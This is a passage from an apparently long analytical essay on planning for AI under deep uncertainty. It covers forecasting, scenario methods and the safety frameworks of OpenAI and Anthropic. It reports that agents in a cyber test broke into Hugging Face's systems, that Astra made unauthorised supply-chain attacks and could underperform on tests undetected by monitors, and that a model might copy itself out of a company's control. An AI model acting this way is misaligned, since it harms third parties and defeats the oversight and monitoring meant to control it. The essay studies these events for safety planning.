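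A larger break appeared in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, then

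loss = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens

so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record, which covers 13 models tested on its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Because loss is a logarithm, the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

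The break may be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no matching break in the Epoch index. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

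Planners could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model can do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to later training.

### Does disagreement make a question deeply uncertain?

Convergence Analysis concludes from the forecasting record that AI strategists should compare actions across several scenarios and use forecasts to help decide which scenarios matter most. By Lempert and colleagues' definition, disagreement about probabilities is enough to make a decision deeply uncertain, and the experts and superforecasters disagreed about them in 2022.

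Someone who shares John Broome's view would answer that rough probabilities are still available and a planner who ignores them throws away information. Forecasters can also score their predictions and correct them. Between 2025 and 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI would affect society by 2040.

The dispute over extinction forecasts matters in practice when it would change a decision. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above 0.2%. The median expert (3%) and the median superforecaster (0.38%) would both adopt it, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. If the safeguard costs more and is worth it only above 1.4%, only the expert would adopt it.

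Averaging the two figures does not settle the decision, because the result depends on the type of average. The ordinary average is 1.7%, which favours the safeguard, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is only 1.1%, which does not. Whether uncertainty is deep therefore depends on the decision as well as the question.

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. A planner can use one expert's uncertainty directly in an expected-value calculation. To include the disagreement, the planner also has to decide how much weight to give each expert.

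### Which kind of planning fits each question

The table places the six questions on Walker's scale. These placements are judgements, and a planner with better evidence could move a question up or down.

| Question | Level | Planning that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Capability over the next year | 2 | A forecast with a margin for sudden change |
| Speed at which rivals copy a breakthrough | 3 | A robust plan, tested against short and long leads |
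| AI speeding up AI research | 3 | An adaptive plan with signposts |
| Alignment of much stronger systems | 4 | Hedging actions taken before anyone knows the answer |
| Behaviour of states | 4 | An adaptive plan, with a shared goal where others will join |
| What a good outcome is | Outside the scale | Agreement on outcomes to avoid |

The levels would be the same on the McKinsey scale, except that capability over the next year would be at level 3 because the possible scores form a continuous range.

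Forecasters have several years of AI capability measurements and can attach probabilities to a range of scores for the next year. A company can use such a forecast to decide how many people it needs to test its next model. But it should allow for a break in the trend like the one in 2024, since the spread of scores around an old trend is little help in predicting when that trend will end.

**Copying.** The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If both companies sped up for the same reason, a leading rival needed about a year to catch up. That is only one case, and rivals may understand an advance but lack the means to copy it. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity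 since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Planners can list plausible delays before rivals catch up but have little basis for giving them odds, so a plan that works only with a two-year lead is fragile.

**AI speeding up AI research.** People disagree about how this process works, as well as how likely different outcomes are. METR (2025) surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters and noted significant disagreement over what measurements of AI's research ability would imply. Direct access to a company has not resolved this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain.

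The cause of the break in OpenAI's loss is just as unclear. AI may have helped improve the training, but gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and applied two years of human research at once. Nostalgebraist similarly suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from the training methods behind reasoning models, which it adopted later than OpenAI did. More data should help distinguish between these explanations, so planners can watch for signposts such as a further acceleration that human research cannot explain.

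**Alignment.** Developers cannot test a method on a system that does not exist yet. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, quoted by Convergence Analysis, describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard alignment will be, but these scenarios do not show how a method would fail. The clearest signpost might be the failure itself, which could come too late, so planners have a reason to hedge early. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), cites uncertainty about alignment as the reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

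Government behavior is hard to predict because governments respond to one another and to forecasts of their rivals' actions, and a new leader can reverse a policy. A clear proposal may still help them coordinate, as Courtney and colleagues argued about companies. A fixed goal could therefore be useful even though nobody can predict whether it will succeed, provided its supporters prepare for other governments to refuse it.

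**A good outcome.** Better forecasts cannot settle what people should want. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with Claude users in 159 countries, the same person often expressed both hope and alarm. Anthropic also found that public debate largely lacked a vision of AI going well. Without an agreed goal, planners can still work back from outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, as Robinson suggested for backcasting, and leave other outcomes open.

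These levels change with the time horizon. Capability is at level 2 for the next year, but the experts' middle range for AGI runs from 2039 to 2065, so a plan for the 2040s has to work both with and without AGI. Alignment is easier to judge over a shorter horizon because developers can test the next model before releasing it. A developer could use a forecast to set its testing budget for 2027, but for 2037 it would need a plan with triggers for starting the work earlier or later.

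## AI strategists name the goal first, then add scenarios (2020 to 2026)

Even an adaptive plan needs a purpose, and many AI strategists think people should settle that purpose first. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should begin by reaching existential security, a condition in which the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential is low and stays low. Once safe, people could take as long as they needed to work out what future they want, a period Ord calls the long reflection.

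Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock of Convergence Analysis applied this idea to AI in 2024. They argue that AI governance should aim to make existential risk from AI negligible permanently, or at least until people have had time to plan their future carefully. They say a theory of victory needs an endgame that achieves this and a plausible strategy for reaching it.

### The case for starting from the endgame

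Katzke and Bullock think it is easier to work towards one outcome than to avoid many. People who plan only against threats need separate defences against misuse, accidents and loss of control, and one defence may undermine another. These planners may also be pursuing incompatible endgames without saying so.

The two researchers support this with an analogy to chess. They quote the former world champion José Raúl Capablanca, who told players to study the endgame "before everything else". They add that new players often fall into opening traps. Beginners can learn the London System instead of learning to avoid each trap. It is an arrangement of pieces they can set up without thinking much about the opponent's replies.

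The chess comparison only partly supports naming the goal first. Players can master endings because the rules never change and few pieces are left, and neither is true of AI policy. The London System is a way of starting the game that holds up against many replies, so it is closer to a robust plan than to an end state.

Someone could object that societies manage most dangers continually and never eliminate them. Katzke and Bullock answer that this is not enough for an existential risk, because any risk that stays above a negligible level makes catastrophe all but certain in the end. Katzke gives the arithmetic in an earlier post for Convergence Analysis. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance over a century is

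1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Continual management can pass this test if it keeps lowering the annual risk, but not if the risk stays steady. For example, if the annual risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth every year, the total risk stays below 10%, however long people wait. Katzke accepts that total risk might approach a limit if the annual risk kept decreasing.

Katzke and Bullock's standard is also looser than "negligible" suggests. They ask for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the annual risk is constant, an expected time of 500 years means a risk of 0.2% a year, or about 18% a century. Five hundred years might be long enough for a long reflection, but few people would want to accept that level of risk permanently.

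These AI strategists take nuclear weapons as their main precedent. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States could use its monopoly on the bomb to make other countries disarm, through one or two brief wars if necessary. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war and called for a world government. Neither idea succeeded, and the monopoly Russell's idea relied on ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

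Countries have since avoided nuclear war for decades without reaching an endgame. This is only weak evidence that managing the danger is safe enough, because even with a 1% risk of nuclear war each year, there would be a 45% chance of avoiding it for 80 years.

### How robustness turns a goal into conditionals

Katzke and Bullock also want a theory of victory to be robust, by which they mean that it works in every plausible scenario. A scenario is one combination of answers to the main unknowns, such as when transformative AI arrives, how quickly it then improves and how hard it is to make safe. They doubt that one endgame and one strategy could work in every scenario, and instead expect a set of conditional plans, such as pursuing endgame A with strategy X in one scenario and endgame B with strategy Y in another.

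This is a large concession to adaptive planning. Planners can follow such conditionals only if they have signposts for each scenario and triggers that allow for lead times. Russell's proposal, for example, would have needed an expiry date, because it could work only until another country had the bomb. With these additions, a set of conditionals looks more like a pathways map than a backcast.

Katzke and Bullock's advice on what to do now is also close to what the Dutch water planners did, which was to start with steps that several pathways shared. If no theory of victory is clearly best, they suggest measures that support several of them, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening the organisations that work on AI governance. They would "go all in" on one theory, or a small compatible group, only if few such measures exist.

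The AI strategists keep a fixed standard from end-state planning. Every endgame in the set must be secure and leave humanity's options open. Adaptive planners also have fixed standards, such as the flood-safety level a town's dike must meet. The two groups' remaining disagreement is about how fully to describe the safe state before acting.

### From nine scenarios to fifteen million

A plan that has to work in every plausible scenario becomes harder to check as the number of unknowns grows. Katzke starts by combining the economist Anton Korinek's three timelines for AGI (business as usual, about 20 years and about five years) with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. These two unknowns give nine scenarios, few enough to think through one by one. Katzke puts the usual limit for this kind of reasoning at four to six unknowns.

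Hua and Belfield reached that limit in a study of whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law as AI developed. Four of their unknowns had three possible values each, and a fifth had six, which makes 486 scenarios. They mostly examined the unknowns one at a time instead.

That shortcut can mislead planners because unknowns interact. Someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to difficult alignment. But if alignment turns out to be easy, the same person might want AGI sooner, for its benefits. Studying timelines separately from alignment would miss this interaction.

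Kilian and colleagues listed 14 unknowns with a total of 47 possible values. Katzke reports that these can combine into 15,116,544 scenarios, which would take an analyst almost 29 years to review, working nonstop at one minute each. Kilian's team made the problem manageable by surveying experts on each unknown and using a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters in the answers. Katzke points out, however, that the four scenarios are only as accurate as the experts' predictions, and that experts have a poor record of predicting AI.

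For robust decision making, a sample of a few thousand combinations would be enough. But analysts would also need a model that calculates each policy's outcome in each scenario, and a list of scenarios doesn't provide one.

Forecasts have the same gap, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. The report recommends asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would differ under another investment policy.

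### Proposals to simulate AI policy

The forum series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* proposed in 2023 that researchers build an agent-based model for AI governance, in which many simulated actors follow simple rules and affect one another. The actors could include AI companies, regulators and the public. The uncertainties would include the number of secret AGI projects and how strongly the public resists. The policy levers could include licences, audits and monitoring of the chip supply chain. An algorithm would look for policies that work in the worst-performing futures, then test them in tens of thousands of others.

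One reader asked whether anyone had tried this, even with a very simple model. The author answered that no one had yet applied methods for deep uncertainty to models of AI governance, and that earlier models mostly used game theory or standard economics.

Other readers objected to the reasoning in the first article, *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, which argues that expected-utility thinking becomes useless without probabilities. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version called minimising regret "maximally ambiguity averse" and warned that it could sacrifice large benefits or neglect bad outcomes that are much more likely than the worst one. The author agreed that planners should not focus on wildly unrealistic cases and suggested letting the people affected help choose the scenarios, which brings back rough judgements of probability.

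Another reader asked why a planner who knows nothing about the odds can't treat all outcomes as equally likely. In the reader's example, an action will gain 1,000 points, gain 500 or lose 500, and nobody can learn more before deciding. The average is a gain of about 333 points, so acting beats doing nothing.

A third reader replied that every new scenario changes the weight of all the others. In the example, if a planner lists four ways of losing 500 points instead of one, the average falls to −83 and doing nothing looks better, although she has learned nothing new about the world.

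In the discussion, the author narrowed the claim, saying that expected utility was still useful in daily life but needed more caution in complex models. This is easier to defend than the article's original statement.

A LessWrong reader argued that any policy will override some people's values, so analysts may as well combine all values into one score. Keeping the scores separate shows people what they would give up before they decide, but they still have to make the decision themselves, as the Colorado River states found.

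### What analysts have built since

Three years later, Drescher (2026) made a similar proposal in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* and still knew of no one doing it. Drescher wants a shared computer model that think tanks could adapt to test their plans against tens of thousands of futures, including a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

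Drescher explains the idea with the board game Othello. A player who plans a whole game around the opponent's most likely moves has to improvise as soon as the opponent does something else. A better approach is to test a general rule, such as keeping as many moves available as possible, in billions of simulated games, and prepare for the positions where the rule fails. But a computer can simulate Othello perfectly because the game's rules are complete, and nobody has equally reliable rules for how governments and AI companies behave.

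Drescher also warns that if several think tanks tested their plans on versions of the same model, they could all miss the same threat, whereas groups that work separately tend to make different mistakes.

One application of robust decision making to AI existed by then, at RAND. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) simulated 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of futures, which differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far production tasks complement one another. Sytsma distinguished horizontal automation, in which machines take over work that people do, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already do.

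All the best-performing packages strongly encouraged vertical automation, whether the aim was growth or equality. For governments that want to maintain past growth while limiting inequality, Sytsma suggests also moderately restraining horizontal automation. Whether to restrain or support it depends mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself. A government could therefore track both factors as signposts.

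Sytsma defines a policy's robustness as its probability of achieving the desired results across scenarios. The scenarios have no agreed probabilities, so this is better understood as the share of simulated cases in which the policy succeeds. The model covers only growth and inequality, so it can't help anyone choose between theories of victory for existential risk.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative language models to rewrite and evaluate large numbers of scenarios. This avoids having to write equations, but the results depend on the model's estimates of what is plausible, which are hard to check for events that have never happened.

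*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance, and recommends it more for revealing unintended consequences than for prediction. Automation policy suits this use because economists have long studied how firms and workers respond to incentives. Analysts simulating loss of control over a very capable AI system would have to invent most of the relationships in their model. The model could still expose contradictions in a plan, but it would be poor evidence that the plan works.

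### Goals that fix only a direction

Strategists can also make the goal less sensitive to the scenario by describing it broadly. Ord's long reflection does this by postponing the question of what the best future is. Similarly, the philosopher William MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean an intermediate state of society that is on course for a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. A utopia, by contrast, describes the final society.

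Another RAND publication, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), names two interdependent prerequisites for humanity to benefit from AI. People must be able to live alongside AI while retaining meaningful agency, and a global security system must keep rivals stable enough for them to build such an arrangement.

A goal helps with planning only if it rules out something people might otherwise do. The entries in the table are interpretations of what, if anything, each goal rules out.

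| Goal | Choices it rules out | Choices it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Existential security | Accepting a steady risk of catastrophe forever | Whether to stop building advanced AI or use it for defence |
| Long reflection | Fixing humanity's values or rulers permanently before people have considered the alternatives | Who takes part, and when it ends |
| Viatopia | Committing early to one ideal society | Which intermediate states qualify |
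| Human agency and global stability | Giving AI systems powers that people cannot take back | How fast to develop AI, and who controls it |

All four goals count against giving an AI system permanent authority over a country's armed forces. But they don't settle whether a government should let a company publish a powerful model for anyone to download. One supporter of existential security would refuse because criminals could use the model, and another would agree because defenders could use it too. The goal of global stability is just as ambiguous when a country has to choose between slowing down to reassure its rivals and speeding up to stay ahead of them.

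These goals mostly rule out irreversible steps, which adaptive planners already have reason to avoid because of option value. Existential security also requires people to reduce existential risk, so a government that kept every option open but only watched and waited would not achieve it.

Security can also conflict with keeping options open. Katzke and Bullock discuss an endgame in which one well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, has the power to enforce safety everywhere. This arrangement might be very secure, but a mistake in its design could trap humanity in a bad future. A broad goal lets people support both aims, but they would have to rank them to decide whether to build this.

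Broad goals are easier to agree on. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the RAND paper for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, was most struck by its argument that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they can no longer determine their own course. In Lindblom's example, liberals and conservatives supported the same pension policy for different reasons. The two governments might do the reverse, supporting the same purpose but disagreeing about every policy that follows from it.

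### Coordinating without a commander

Mission command requires a single commander, and nobody has that authority over AI companies, infrastructure operators and governments together. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry as a substitute.

A public authority would run the registry, and an independent panel would choose its scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for each relevant scenario. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and which resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and point out gaps and conflicts. Sherman did something similar when he restated Grant's aim in his own words, but the registry would let organisations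 of equal rank check one another's plans.

The organisations would not need to agree on how likely each scenario is. Mengesha thinks just knowing one another's plans would help, and cites experiments in which players contribute money to avert a shared disaster. When the players don't know how much money is needed, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to doubts about what the others will do. A registry could reduce those doubts, but the experiments tested uncertainty about the amount needed, not the effect of a registry.

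Companies have reason to keep their plans vague, since published triggers limit how they can respond to competitors. Mengesha therefore suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing resources or government contracts. Organisations could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, puts more weight on deliberation, in which experts, decision-makers and the public work out robust solutions together.

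A national authority could enforce a bond against a company, which is subject to its laws, but not against another country. If American and Chinese plans for the same emergency clashed, a shared registry could reveal the conflict beforehand, but one government would still have to agree to change its plan.

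## AI companies plan by trigger: iterative deployment and if-then commitments (2023 to 2026)

A company can write its own plan without waiting for rivals or governments to agree on one. Since 2023, the leading AI developers have planned adaptively in three ways. They have chosen research that should be useful no matter how hard it is to make AI safe, released systems in steps, and made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specific measure if an AI system shows a specific capability.

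Convergence Analysis explains that in 2023 Anthropic planned to develop better techniques for making AI safe and better ways to measure how safe a system is, in its optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases alike. If safety proves easy, the techniques will help developers build beneficial systems and the measurements will confirm that they are safe. If it proves impossible, the techniques will fail and the measurements will help convince others of the danger. The research is robust because it is useful in every case. But repeated failure is a poor trigger because researchers can always hope that the next technique will work.

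OpenAI has relied on iterative deployment, releasing systems in steps and using what happens at each step to improve the safeguards for the next. When it published its first safety framework, OpenAI (2023) credited this experience with improving its safety work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example in which the company allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, found kinds of failure that its tests had missed, paused access and built new tests from what it had seen.

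Iterative deployment is a practical way to learn when a failure does little harm and the company can withdraw the model. Because releasing a model is a bad way to find out whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, companies use if-then commitments for dangers of that kind.

### OpenAI's framework as an adaptive pathway

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause immediate or irremediable harm by killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It has three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold in a category if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route.

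The table compares the Critical threshold for cyberattacks with the parts of an adaptive pathway.

| Part | What the framework contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Automated test scores, with closer study by experts where needed | Assurance that a model has not hidden its ability |
| Trigger | Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it can carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | A measurable cut-off, such as how many systems count as "many" |
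| Prepared action | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | The Critical standard |
| Responsible body | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees | Anyone outside the company with power to enforce a halt |
| Lead time | Work on safeguards starts when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | An estimate of how long that work takes |

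The missing standard is a serious gap. Water planners choose the next action before the present one fails, but OpenAI put off writing the conditions for ending a halt, expecting to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the blog AI Lab Watch, also objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

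Lead time matters because capabilities have risen quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks, and by August it could not rule out that the next one was Critical. If Critical safeguards take nine months to build, then to have them ready by August, OpenAI would have had to start before it released its first High model.

The threshold for AI research has a similar problem. One sign that AI has reached the Critical level is that OpenAI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI will have produced about three generations before this sign is confirmed. The framework also includes an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist.

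OpenAI has set response times for a narrower problem, a model that misbehaves during training or testing. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Research systems must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

It is less clear who does the preparatory work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

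### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI had already slowed down for another reason. Weeks earlier, agents in one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller runs continued. OpenAI also promised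 to revise the framework, most of whose text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

Whether this counts as the required halt depends on how strictly one reads the framework. OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra, and it resumed large-scale training four days before it formally applied the rating. In its defence, the framework requires a halt only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI introduced stricter rules as soon as it suspected a Critical capability. The company estimated that monitoring under these rules used computing power equal to about 20% of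 what the monitored models used. But the two-week pause followed the break-in, so the trigger explains only part of the slowdown.

The rating itself looks correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. That version lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so the testers asked for an attack on the official release, which took Astra another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

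The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since provided stronger evidence. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had its security design reviewed and planted no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, broke in on all 12 runs. The original GPT-6 Astra also broke in, which fits OpenAI's Critical rating. AISI switched off both models' safeguards and left the network undefended, so the test shows what the models can do but doesn't measure how dangerous the public versions are.

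The evidence on the safeguards is less reassuring. OpenAI gave Astra very hard tasks that it could cheat on by attacking nearby systems. Astra never tried to, while its predecessor tried in 56% of tests. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people install. OpenAI had by then added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

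OpenAI also found that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it. Dewar advised choosing signposts that are hard to fake. A capability test may stop meeting that standard as models improve.

OpenAI also applied iterative deployment to the release. It first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber functions and planned to admit more defenders later. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack, and the version for approved defenders completed 92%.

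### How the promises to pause changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the policy's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the commitment covered both development and deployment.

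Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work, and risk reports with provisions for outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps these parts.

Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

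OpenAI loosened its rules earlier. Until April 2025 it had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the 2025 framework it can release High models once it has adequate safeguards. It can also relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

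OpenAI's change is partly one of definition. The 2025 levels rate what a model can do when it does not refuse dangerous requests, so a High model with good safeguards may pose less risk than its label suggests.

Google DeepMind's triggers are its Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha writes that all three companies have firmly committed to halting or withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards, but this is no longer true of Anthropic.

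### Adaptation or weakening

Assumption-based planning offers one defense of Anthropic's change. The pause depended on the assumption that other developers would come to share Anthropic's view of the risks. They did not, and under this method planners should change a plan when a load-bearing assumption fails.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke a promise, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. A promise to pause differs from a flood plan because part of its value comes from being hard to revise. Rivals and governments can rely on it only if they expect the company to keep it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

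One way to distinguish learning from weakened commitments is to check whether the company wrote down the exception before needing it. OpenAI did this with its clause about rivals. Mengesha describes an exception in Anthropic's earlier policy too, which let the company lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without them. But in 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause, which supports the critics' view.

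A company that is learning should sometimes also find that its rules were too lax. OpenAI's move to stricter monitoring and isolation in August 2026 fits this description, although an accident prompted some of the changes. If a company's revisions nearly always make it easier to release models, competition is a more likely explanation than learning.

The risk reports that replace Anthropic's old pause rule could give outsiders more information than the earlier policy did, but they cannot stop a training run. If Anthropic delays a model because of a serious danger described in a report, the new system will have done what the old rule was meant to do. To assess the change, it would also help to know how close Anthropic's models were to triggering the pause when the company removed it.

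Anthropic acknowledges that competition influenced its decision. The decision may still have been right, because pausing alone could increase the danger if rivals were close behind and less careful. This argument would be much weaker if Anthropic had a long lead or its rivals were willing to pause too.

### Dangers that no single company's triggers cover

Mengesha uses ideas from robust decision making to criticise company frameworks, but doesn't simulate any futures. He asks whether the frameworks would still work if prevention failed, and concludes that they control one company's releases well but handle dangers that cross fields or organisations poorly. For example, a cyberattack might disable a laboratory's biological safety systems. Or a model might copy itself out of a company's control but be unable to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation was.

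OpenAI's framework connects some fields. It requires a report on safeguards against misalignment for a model that has High or Critical capability in any category and can also carry out long attacks without human direction. But the requirement covers only OpenAI's own models.

Mengesha therefore wants some triggers to be based on effects on society as well as test scores. In his proposed registry of responses, organisations would also disclose how they get from a warning to a decision. OpenAI announced the Astra rating on 1 September, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience in December, after AISI's test. With a registry, hospitals and power companies could have decided beforehand what to do when any developer reported a Critical model, and started doing it in September.

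He does not expect companies to provide enough of this voluntarily, because the company that slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the cost of a benefit everyone shares. False alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it. Indicators also need constant upkeep, or they become occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

### Deliberate or emergent?

In Mintzberg's terms, the companies' realised strategies are part deliberate and part emergent. OpenAI's release of Astra was mostly deliberate, because it followed a framework that has allowed the company since 2025 to keep releasing more capable models with stronger safeguards.

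OpenAI's monitoring looks more emergent. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the company mainly monitored internal coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest. It then extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on its stronger models. After the first warning about Astra, it began monitoring every use of that model with tools, and it later adapted the system for customers. Each step responded to an accident, a test result or experience inside the company.

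Anthropic's pause is now an unrealised strategy. The strategy that replaced it resembles what Mintzberg and Waters called an imposed strategy, because Anthropic attributes the change largely to competitors and weak regulation. But Anthropic also chose to keep competing at the frontier, so outside pressure only partly explains the change.

As with Honda, the published record is a poor guide to what leaders intended. Anthropic (2026) describes its approach to managing risk as "proportional, iterative, and exportable", so its leaders may always have expected to revise the promise to pause. If so, they revised it deliberately, and only people who had relied on it were surprised.

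## Governments and institutes plan for several AI futures (2025 and 2026)

An AI company can write triggers for its own models, but a government also has to decide which chips its companies may sell abroad, what research to fund and whether to pass laws about systems that don't exist yet. The right choices depend on how fast AI improves, how easily rivals copy it and what other countries do. Since 2025, former officials, lawyers and researchers have proposed ways to make these choices without settling those questions first.

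The most detailed scheme comes from Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems for the US government. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, they complain that confident advice about AI rests on hidden assumptions. People who want to put most of the money into the most advanced models assume that rivals will struggle to copy a breakthrough, while those who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

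### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions and allow two answers to each:

- Will AI advance to superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", reaching limits for a while and doing much better at coding and mathematics than at judgement?
- Will catching up be easy or hard? It is easy if rivals can steal a model or train a weaker one to imitate it, which is called distillation. It is hard if the best models depend on hardware, data and expertise that take years to build up.
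- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or is it concentrating on using AI widely and copying breakthroughs later?

The combinations give eight worlds, each with its own priorities for the United States.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
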